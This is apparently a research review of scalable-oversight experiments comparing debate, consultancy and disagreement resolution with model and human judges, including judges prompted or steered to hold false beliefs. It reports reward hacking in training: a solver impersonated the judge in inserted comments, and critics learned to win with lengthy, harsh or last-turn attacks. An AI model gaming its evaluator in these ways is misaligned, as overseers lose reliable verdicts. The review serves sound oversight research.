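The proposers were right on 55 to 78 per cent of problems, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore use a measure called macro-F1. They calculate a score for the right solutions and another for the wrong ones, and average the two. Each score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

h is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, f is the number of right solutions it rejects, and m is the number of wrong solutions it accepts.

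Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 gives 75 correct verdicts. Its F1 score is 0.86 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. A second judge approves 62 of the right solutions and rejects 13 of the wrong ones, which also makes 75 correct verdicts. Its F1 scores are 0.83 and 0.51, for a macro-F1 of 0.67.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first criticism | Debate |
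|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
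| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code, debate beat consultancy by about 16 points with Opus and by 14 with both Gemini and the larger Qwen pairing. The other two pairings showed no significant difference, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

An earlier version of the work covered only those five pairings. The researchers added the mathematics results in June 2026 and now count five successes out of eight. The two new successes are weaker than they look, because the consultant's speeches made judges worse on mathematics. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. On the three successful code and logic pairings, judges scored 15 to 19 points higher after a debate than when they saw only the solution.

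The gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code also depends on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally instructed the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, which cut the gain from 14 to 7.3 points. The researchers consider the smaller figure more reliable.

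Julian Michael worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because judges approve fewer solutions after a debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that if judges guessed at random, with the approval rates seen for the larger Qwen pairing on code, macro-F1 would differ by only about one point. In plain accuracy, debate led consultancy by roughly 11 points for both logic pairings and 8 for that Qwen pairing.

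Most of the improvement came from judges wrongly approving fewer solutions. With Gemini, wrongful approvals fell from 18.3 per cent of all questions in consultancy to 8.3 per cent in debate, while wrongful rejections barely changed. Wrongful approvals are more harmful than wrongful rejections if developers train on the verdicts.

### Checking the critic or copying it

The researchers found that debate helped on code and logic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism for itself.

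In the two pairings where debate failed on code, the critic had almost no advantage over its judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the critic for the smaller Qwen judge was only 0.7 points better. The judge can benefit only if the critic checks solutions better than the judge does. People often expect debate to work because debaters are better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this was true in every pairing, including these two.

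Two transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a requested total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program accepted a request for 3. When the larger Qwen judge was given only the program, it tried the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a three-node case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

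The gpt-oss judge faced a program that printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. (A judge that could run the program would have seen the error at once, so part of the gap on code comes from lacking a tool.)

This difference was common. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The drop is large, though the exact percentages are uncertain because a language model labelled these transcripts and no person checked its labels.

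The June version casts more doubt on whether even the successful judges were checking the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are wrong more often on hard questions, which probably explains some of the fall. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge merely approves.

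The experiment doesn't show whether the judge's checking matters separately. On the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own, as we would expect if the judge had copied the critic. Both conditions also held or failed together in all five original pairings, so their effects can't be separated.

Whether the judge is copying the critic matters a great deal for oversight, because if it is, the critic is in effect the overseer and the result depends on the critic being honest. Here, the instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review, and the critic was free to agree. Michael objected that this sounded less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader", and said that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case.

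Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. On the three successful code and logic pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94 to 99 per cent of questions. With the smallest judge, rebuttals switched 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but its accuracy hardly changed. A single criticism therefore seems to be enough when a developer only wants a verdict on a finished answer. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from rebuttals during training.

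### The same team's earlier failure

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3 4B judged Qwen3 8B. Judges did as well or better when they saw the proposed solutions without arguments.

The worst results came from programming debates in which both GPT-5-mini proposers were wrong. Judges recognised this in only 11 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent when each proposer spoke separately. The researchers thought that judges tend to assume one debater must be right when they see two confident debaters answering each other's objections. They concluded that the judge's ability was the main obstacle.

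They later attributed the programming results instead to faulty tests or ambiguous instructions in many of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge approved them, so all three were marked wrong. After a stricter review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in the original collection, the team stopped using it.

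Faulty tests can't fully explain debate's poor results, since debate also did poorly on the logic puzzles in February, where weak judges are a likely cause. Qwen3 4B judged in both experiments and did not clearly benefit from debate in either. But the team also changed the tasks, the debaters and the format between them, including dropping debates between two proposers, so stronger judges aren't the only cause of the improvement.

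### When the advisers settle it themselves

A procedure that requires less of the judge gives the opposite pattern, with the weakest judges gaining most. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding information is a poor way to simulate a gap in ability, so they too let the judge see the whole question. They used very hard exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In their debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

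| Advisers | Judge alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both far weaker than the advisers on these questions. After a debate, they did about as well as random guessing between the two answers. They did much better on average with disagreement resolution, though with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers they did worse than when each adviser made its case separately.

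To see how the judge's strength affected the results, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the stronger ones.

The weakest judges gained because they had almost nothing left to decide. The advisers came to agree on at least 96 per cent of questions, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge that always accepts the consensus needs no ability of its own and is exactly as accurate as the advisers. On average, the advisers' answers after discussion were slightly less accurate than the better adviser's had been before it, although the judge would not have known which adviser to follow.

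Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to answer correctly, and warn that the two may agree on a wrong answer. Their procedure may be a good way to combine honest models, but it provides little protection against dishonest ones, since a judge that accepted 605 of the 607 answers the advisers agreed on would probably accept a false one.

### Training against a weaker judge

In the experiments described so far, the debaters had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn what fools the judge, and two experiments in 2026 tested whether a critic prevents this.

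In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that saw the whole problem and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. This training did not use the answer key.

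Without a critic, the solver soon learned to trick the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about nine times in ten. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy.

At their best, the solver trained with a critic was right on 74.7 per cent of new problems and the solver trained without one on 72.6 per cent. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap:

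(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, and the stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and it's time to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They expect a critic to learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. But the limit could keep the critic from fully explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words.

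Wells and colleagues, whose work the DeepMind paper discusses, saw this happen in a similar experiment. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3 30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, it agreed with the solver at first, then attacked in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still rose, and its final accuracy was between those of solvers trained without a critic and solvers trained on the answer key. When Qwen3 30B itself was the judge, all the methods did about equally well. The published curves come from one training run per method, so the ranking is tentative.

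The solver can improve under a bad judge as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones. The DeepMind team saw this when it told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, but the solver still improved about as much as usual. A procedure can therefore be useful for training even when its individual verdicts are poor, and testing only the verdicts would not reveal this.

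In a separate test, the DeepMind team trained a critic with access to the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. This fits the finding on code and logic that a better critic helps only if the judge can use its critiques.

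### How wide the gap was

Dan Valentine asked for debates in which nothing is hidden from the judge, on tasks where the debaters alone do much better than the judge alone. The successes on code and logic come closest to this, and they are better evidence about reasoning gaps than any debate about a story the judge can't read. They show that some judges who can see the whole problem catch more errors when a stronger model criticises the solution.

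But the gaps were narrow. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of one model, and in the DeepMind experiment the judge could solve 67 per cent of the new problems itself, only eight percentage points below the best solver trained with a critic. A person overseeing a superhuman system might not be able to solve any of the problems that matter.

In most of these experiments, the judge also came from the same family as the debaters. Models from one family may find each other's explanations easier to follow, which would make debate look better than it is. They may also share blind spots, so the critic misses the same errors as the judge. Elasky and colleagues think the second effect is more likely and planned to test judges from other families. The DeepMind team warns that a person facing a superhuman AI, or a weak trusted model facing a much stronger one, may fail in entirely different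 ways. The team adds that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a narrow gap would be realistic.

Jiang and colleagues had the widest gap between judges and advisers. Their judges answered about 20 per cent of questions correctly on their own, while their advisers answered up to 65 per cent correctly. Debate left the judge's accuracy at chance, and the procedure that worked did so because the judge no longer made the decision.

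## People without the skill: non-programmers and non-experts

The gap in skill between two versions of one model is small compared with the gap between a language model and a person who has never written a program. Such a person is a natural judge for questions about code, because the experimenter doesn't have to hide anything or set a time limit. In 2024, David Rein and colleagues at New York University ran two pilots with such judges, which Rein described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Earlier debates with human judges had mostly relied on hiding a story from the judge, and the team wanted to know whether debate could work across a large, general gap in expertise.

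### Judging code without knowing how to program

The judges were five people who could not program but had already worked on Khan and colleagues' debates. For each question, they saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would give. Models argued for the outputs in debates and consultancies, and the judges could question the models and search the web.

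One function took the numbers 8 and 3. It wrote down the remainder of 8 ÷ 3, which is 2, then subtracted 3 from the 8 and repeated the process until it reached zero or less:

8 → 5 → 2 → −1

The numbers 8, 5 and 2 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the function returns 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 in base 3, and the function looks a lot like the usual program for that conversion. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on this question.

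| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easier | Harder |
| Debaters and advisers | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average searches, debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average searches, consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Judges did slightly better with one adviser (consultancy) than with two debaters, but a difference of three verdicts in 20 could easily be due to chance. Rein was worried that the judges did so well in consultancy.

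The models were bad at defending wrong answers. One adviser had to argue that a function for counting sentences that begin with "I" would find one in "Hello world". It appealed to the function's "abstract logic", and the judge noticed that the adviser had no solid evidence. Another adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5. On one question, the judge worked through the program by hand.

The team switched to harder questions and a different model, but Claude refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On easy questions it sometimes changed sides and argued for the right answer. The team also gave the dishonest models a doctored record of the program running, with false values for the variables, so that they could lie in more detail, but this helped only a little. On the harder questions, the models defending the right answer also made too many mistakes, and the team dropped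 the project.

### Checking that there is a gap

Rein's reason for stopping can also be used to check whether other experiments are valid. If a dishonest adviser can't fool the judge, the experiment has no gap that debate needs to close, because there is no deception to protect the judge from. Rein therefore doesn't count the pilots as a negative result for debate.

Overall accuracy in consultancy is a poor guide here because it includes the honest advisers. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.625 per cent when the adviser was honest, 87.5 per cent when it was dishonest, and 70 per cent overall. If d is the share of dishonest advisers, then

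87.5d + 65.625(1 − d) = 70

which gives d = 0.2. Only two of the ten advisers were dishonest, and neither fooled the judge. The one wrong verdict came after a conversation with an honest adviser. The same calculation for the first pilot gives five dishonest advisers, who also fooled nobody.

The dishonest advisers therefore failed in all seven attempts. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40 per cent of the time. Advisers with that success rate would have about a 3 per cent chance (0.6⁷) of failing seven times in a row, so the pilots seem to fail the check. The second pilot is weak evidence by itself, since the chance of two failures in a row is 36 per cent.

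Despite the failed check, the judges may have understood little of the code. Their gap in skill may have been large, with no adviser good enough to exploit it. One judge in the second pilot trusted an adviser because it gave the same evidence however the judge asked. That adviser was defending the right answer, but one defending a wrong answer could have won the same trust by being equally consistent. Rein concludes that research on this kind of gap needs models that can mislead a judge persuasively, perhaps ones trained to do so.

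The search engine made little difference. In several cases, judges searched only for the name of a variable, not realising that it was a label in that program rather than part of the programming language. Rein found this discouraging, because a judge who looks nothing up has no defence against an adviser that invents consistent rules for the language. A reader suggested that judges ask both models what to search for.

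### Half an hour with the whole web

Better searching may not be enough on hard questions. In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts got only 34 per cent right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes spent on each question. Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after an adjustment for errors they identified in hindsight.

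Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so half an hour with the web took the non-experts less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the experts' score:

(34 − 25) / (65 − 25) ≈ 0.23

Neither missing documents nor haste can explain most of this shortfall. The non-experts probably didn't know which ideas a question depended on, or couldn't use what they found. But the experts also had years of remembered facts, so the figures don't show how much of their advantage came from reasoning.

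The question writers tried to write questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web, so GPQA doesn't measure how often searching fails in general. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, would be an even more misleading measure of people's ability, because it keeps only questions that most non-experts got wrong.

### Checking answers that are usually right

Rein's advisers argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. Recchia and colleagues instead used a model's own answers, which participants knew were usually right. They ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model's direct answer was right 75 per cent of the time.

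In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after it, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after it, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model's direct answer | 75% |

People without the arguments did significantly worse than if they had copied the model. The arguments made no significant difference overall, though they seemed to help when the model was wrong. That last comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

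This experiment passes a version of Rein's check, even though nobody told the model to lie. The model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and people got only 72 of these 192 wrongly answered questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a competent liar.

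The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes for each. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of six things to look up, which is close to what the reader had suggested to Rein. The lists didn't help. People were right 73 per cent of the time with them and 74 per cent without. When experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

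Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. The group is small, but seeing the model's answers seems to have pulled people's scores towards the model's own accuracy, helping poor researchers and holding back good ones.

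Deferring to the model may also explain some earlier successes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' exam conversations and found that they were shorter before right answers than before wrong ones. They suggest that people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern isn't conclusive. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit would disappear once the model knew everything the person did.

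### Which flaws people notice

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting an answer because the adviser sounds evasive. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) helps researchers detect this with a collection of long solutions to hard problems in which experts marked the errors. It tested AI models on the collection, not lay people. On medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80 per cent of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34 per cent. A panel of clinicians had supplied the answer key, so a sandwiching experiment may now need more than one expert.

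Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, examined which flaws non-experts find. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals to criticise eight data analyses by an AI model. The professionals saw a plain-English account of each analysis but not the code. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three best performers. The participants still didn't find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

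Lack of technical skill only partly explained why people missed the AI's mistakes. One task was to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people noticed. In a second survey, the researchers set out the AI's method in separate steps, and eight out of nine noticed. When they also listed two alternatives for each step, only four out of nine did. The samples are small, but the results suggest that many people could understand the flaw and hadn't seen it.

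People also found it harder to notice what was missing. Most of these professionals didn't object when the AI ignored holidays in explaining sudden peaks in sales, although the effect of holidays on sales is basic marketing knowledge. An experimenter who recruits people because they lack one skill could easily blame that lack for mistakes that have another cause.

### How well people stand in for future overseers

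The great advantage of human judges is that their confusion and biases are real. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates between models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

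The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models and backfired on none, so a typical trick may have less effect. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, each story always had the same speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing, which is a poor result for debate.

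The people in that experiment had no particular stake in the answer. Other studies, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and one by Carro and colleagues, have chosen human judges based on their existing beliefs.

Motivation is harder to reproduce. Somebody overseeing a powerful AI system would presumably care about the result, whereas one of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers passed the work to someone else. The researchers offered the second group of freelancers an extra $15 for each correct answer. Freelancers who didn't get the lists were 74 per cent accurate with or without this bonus, so lack of effort may not have been the main problem. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and the instructions changed at the same time.

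The choice of participants may matter more. The ten people who worked without AI help scored from 50 to 90 per cent, and a developer hiring overseers would want people from the top of that range. The average score of whoever signed up could therefore underestimate how well oversight would work. The reader who commented on Rein's pilots similarly questioned whether those judges resembled the people who would one day judge superintelligent AI.

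A developer would also train its overseers, and practice can change what kind of help they need. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check factual claims in a chatbot's answers. On their own, the workers were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for an AI checker. On the 280 claims where the AI was least confident, however, a majority vote of the workers was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the AI. Showing workers the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, helped at first on these claims. As the workers improved with practice, this stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards the AI's verdict made them less accurate.

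An experiment with beginners may overstate how much a procedure would help experienced overseers. A programming course would close much of the gap in Rein's pilots, but perhaps no course could prepare people to oversee a system that surpasses every expert. This difference hardly matters in a single session, because people can't learn to program in an hour. In a study that lasts for weeks, participants may learn the skill, so researchers should test them without help at the end as well as at the beginning.

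Using new people each time is expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid their 106 freelancers at least $840 each, about $89,000 in total, for an experiment that could reliably detect only improvements of about eight percentage points or more. Rein considered replacing the human judges with a model, but the model would have to behave like a clever person who knows nothing about programming, and a model that is better at judging is also more likely to know the answer already.

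## Models told to hold false beliefs or to judge as someone else

Feigned ignorance is a cheap way to replace human judges like Rein's. Researchers instruct a capable model to judge as if it lacked certain knowledge or ability. One model can play any number of judges, but it still has the knowledge it was told to judge without.

Other researchers simulate a different weakness by instructing the model to believe something false. Suppose a judge has to say whether various leases allow subletting, and they all do. A judge who hasn't seen the leases and has no opinion needs facts, and without them will be right about half the time. A judge who is sure that no lease allows subletting will be wrong every time unless given a reason to give up that answer.

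### People and models in the same experiment

Carro and colleagues tested false beliefs in human and model judges, collecting 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 100 questions covered ten developments in science and technology, and each paired a true statement with a false one.

The false statement always fitted a false belief about the whole topic. For example, somebody who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed should doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The alternative, that it paid for research and concluded such flights weren't viable, will seem more likely. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". (The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.)

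Each person judged one debate. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Another 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Most of the improvement came from people who held the false general belief. Nine of these 45 people were right before the debate and 20 were right after it. Among the 47 who held the true belief, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33. Neither group's change is statistically significant by itself.

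The result supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests. People in the debate condition happened to start ten points below those in consultancy, which gave them more room to improve. They finished with 53 correct verdicts out of 92, not significantly more than the 46 expected from guessing.

### Three ways to give a model a belief

Without instructions, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested answered 85 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly before any debate. They held few false beliefs for debate to correct, so the researchers had to tell them to hold some.

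The simplest method was a prompt that stated a belief about the topic and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". After the debate, another prompt told the judge to rely only on this belief and the arguments, not on its general knowledge. The judge could change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

The researchers tried two more methods on three small open models. One added a persona to the prompt, with details such as religion, gender and political party. The other changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded these while the model answered science questions in character, for example as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying, and again while it answered as an ordinary assistant. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction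 v for the persona. While the model judged, the researchers replaced the activations h in eight neighbouring layers with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point in the persona's direction, and τ is the lowest value the researchers allow. If τ is 3 and the measure is 1, the formula adds 2v to the activations, which raises the measure to 3. If the measure is already above 3, the formula changes nothing.

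The table gives each model's accuracy before the debate when the researchers tried to make it hold the false belief.

| Model | No intervention | Activations only | Prompt only | Prompt, persona and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74.4% | 65.7% | 25.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 68.2% | 63.1% | 44.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.3% | 23.1% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

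Adding the other two methods to the prompt did not significantly improve how often answers matched the intended belief. Across the three models and both kinds of belief, answers matched 76 per cent of the time with the prompt alone and 79 per cent with all three methods. Changing the activations alone produced a match only 58 per cent of the time.

The intervention may also have done Gemma some general damage. When the researchers pushed its activations towards personas who ought to know the truth, such as a physicist, its accuracy was 61.5 per cent, about 11 points lower than with no intervention. Gemma's low score in the second column may therefore be partly due to a loss of ability rather than a change of belief.

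Debate did not significantly improve any of these small models, with or without an assigned belief, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama with no intervention was right 83 per cent of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42 per cent when it came second.

Qwen's results suggest that accuracy alone is poor evidence of ignorance. With only the prompt, Qwen was right 44.7 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, but after the debates its accuracy fell to 13.5 per cent. A judge with no opinion would have had little reason to side with the false statement so consistently.

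### Ignorance, sincere error or obedience

In their single-judge tests, Carro and colleagues used only the prompt with the larger models. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate. The last row gives the results for people, who already held these beliefs.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
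| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| People | – | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 with the false belief was right on 26 of 198 questions before the debate and 16 after it. A judge who knew nothing would have been right on about 99 by guessing. Anyone who knew about the false belief could reverse Claude's pre-debate verdicts and be right 87 per cent of the time, whereas reversing random guesses would not improve them. The prompt therefore gave Claude something definite and false to apply, rather than making it ignorant.

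Averaging the two belief groups hides this. Before the debate, Claude's combined accuracy was

(91.4 + 13.1) / 2 ≈ 52.3

which looks like the score of a judge who is guessing, although neither half of the verdicts came from guessing.

Sincere error is harder to rule out, because people who really held the false belief scored almost as badly as Claude before the debate, at 20 per cent. After the debate, 13 of the 36 people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while Claude did so in only 13 of 172 cases. Claude also abandoned 23 of its 26 right answers, though the overall fall in its score could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

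Obedience to the prompt would explain this pattern. Claude was told to keep to its perspective, and one side in a debate always argues for that perspective, so Claude could always find a reason to stay in character. The results with a single adviser fit this explanation. Claude's accuracy rose from 11 to 21 per cent with the false belief and fell from 92 to 75 per cent with the true one, so a lone adviser could evidently talk Claude out of either belief when nobody was defending it.

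But a sincere judge might have behaved the same way. Claude's average confidence before the debate was 83 out of 100, compared with 61 for the people who held the false belief, and anyone that confident is hard to persuade. Claude was also told to ignore its general knowledge and could not check what either debater said, so sticking to its assigned belief was not unreasonable. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found the instructions contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how models handle such instructions rather than real changes of belief.

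Two other models did move towards the truth, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 7 right answers out of 198 to 40 and GPT-4o from 35 to 53. These are the most encouraging results for instructed judges, but they don't show that the debate caused the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92 per cent of the time without an assigned belief, so once it was allowed to change its mind, it may have dropped the role and given the answer it would have given anyway.

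To test this, researchers could run a control that gives the judge the same permission after an irrelevant debate, and see whether its accuracy rises just as much. They could also use invented facts, or events from after the model's training, so that the judge has no earlier answer to return to.

Instructed judges also applied their beliefs more rigidly than people do. Before the debates, the models' answers to specific questions agreed with their assigned general belief 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people and the beliefs they already held. A person who doubts that quantum computers exist, for example, may still accept a particular fact about one.

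This rigidity matters when several judges vote. Carro and colleagues sorted people's verdicts into groups of three and took the majority. When most of a group held the false belief, its accuracy rose from 19 to 42 per cent after the debate. When two out of three copies of Claude had the false belief, the majority was right 12 per cent of the time before and after the debate. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but copies of one model with the same instruction mostly make the same ones.

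People who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for people overall. Copies of Claude told to hold the false belief, however, were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A procedure that gives extra weight to confident judges could therefore work well with people and badly with these stand-ins.

### Personas that did not weaken the judge

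Assigning a model somebody's background doesn't always lower its accuracy. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge debates between two copies of GPT-4o about claims such as that cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Half of the judges had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half thought the virus was man-made and masks and vaccines didn't work. The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas copied from these people, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about the virus, and had it judge the same claims.

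| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know about | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew about | 78.5% |

The personas made GPT-4o a better judge. The researchers present this as a reason to use such judges to oversee advanced AI. It may be one, but it also makes the judges poor substitutes for the people they are meant to simulate. In debates, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of the people 66.1 per cent of the time with a persona and 67.9 per cent without one.

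Even that agreement is less than it appears. Two unrelated judges with accuracies of 77.3 and 70.1 per cent would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

0.773 × 0.701 + 0.227 × 0.299 ≈ 0.61

The personas therefore produced only about five points more agreement than accuracy alone would. The same calculation for GPT-4o without a persona gives 58 per cent, about ten points below the actual figure. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent, so the effect depends on the procedure.

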